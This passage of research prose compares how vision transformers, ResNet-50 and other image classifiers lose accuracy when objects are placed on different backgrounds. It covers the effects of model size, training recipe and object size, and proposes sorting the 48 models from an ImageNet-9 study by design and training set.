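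With the lighter recipe, larger vision transformers are less accurate on ImageNet than smaller ones, and their loss at 112 pixels grows with size from 15.7 to 19.7 points. At 56 pixels the loss shrinks from 30.2 to 18.0 points, partly because the large version recognises only 32.8% of such small objects even on their own backgrounds, so its accuracy has less room to fall. Bersch and colleagues found smaller losses for larger vision transformers, but they tested published models, and the larger ones were also more accurate on composites. Size alone doesn't reproduce their result here.

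The heavier recipe alters and blends the training images more strongly, and changes the optimiser and several of its settings. It raised the accuracy of the base transformer by 4.3 points and reduced its loss at 112 pixels by 3.4, but increased its loss at 56 pixels by 8.4. The large transformer shows the same pattern, with more variation between runs. On ResNet-50, by contrast, Fatima and colleagues found that a heavy recipe widened the gap at every size. Whether a recipe narrows the gap may therefore depend on the model's design and on the size of the objects in the test.

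If so, experimenters need to train several designs in several ways, rather than vary design and training one at a time. You's study did this on ImageNet-9, fine-tuning six networks, including ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, on four versions of the training images: the originals, random backgrounds, next-class backgrounds and objects alone. Its main analysis pools the resulting 48 models with ready-made classifiers. Sorting the 48 models' BG-Gaps by design and training set would show whether random backgrounds help ConvNeXt as much as they help ResNet-50, and whether the newer design still has the smaller gap after both have trained on the same images.
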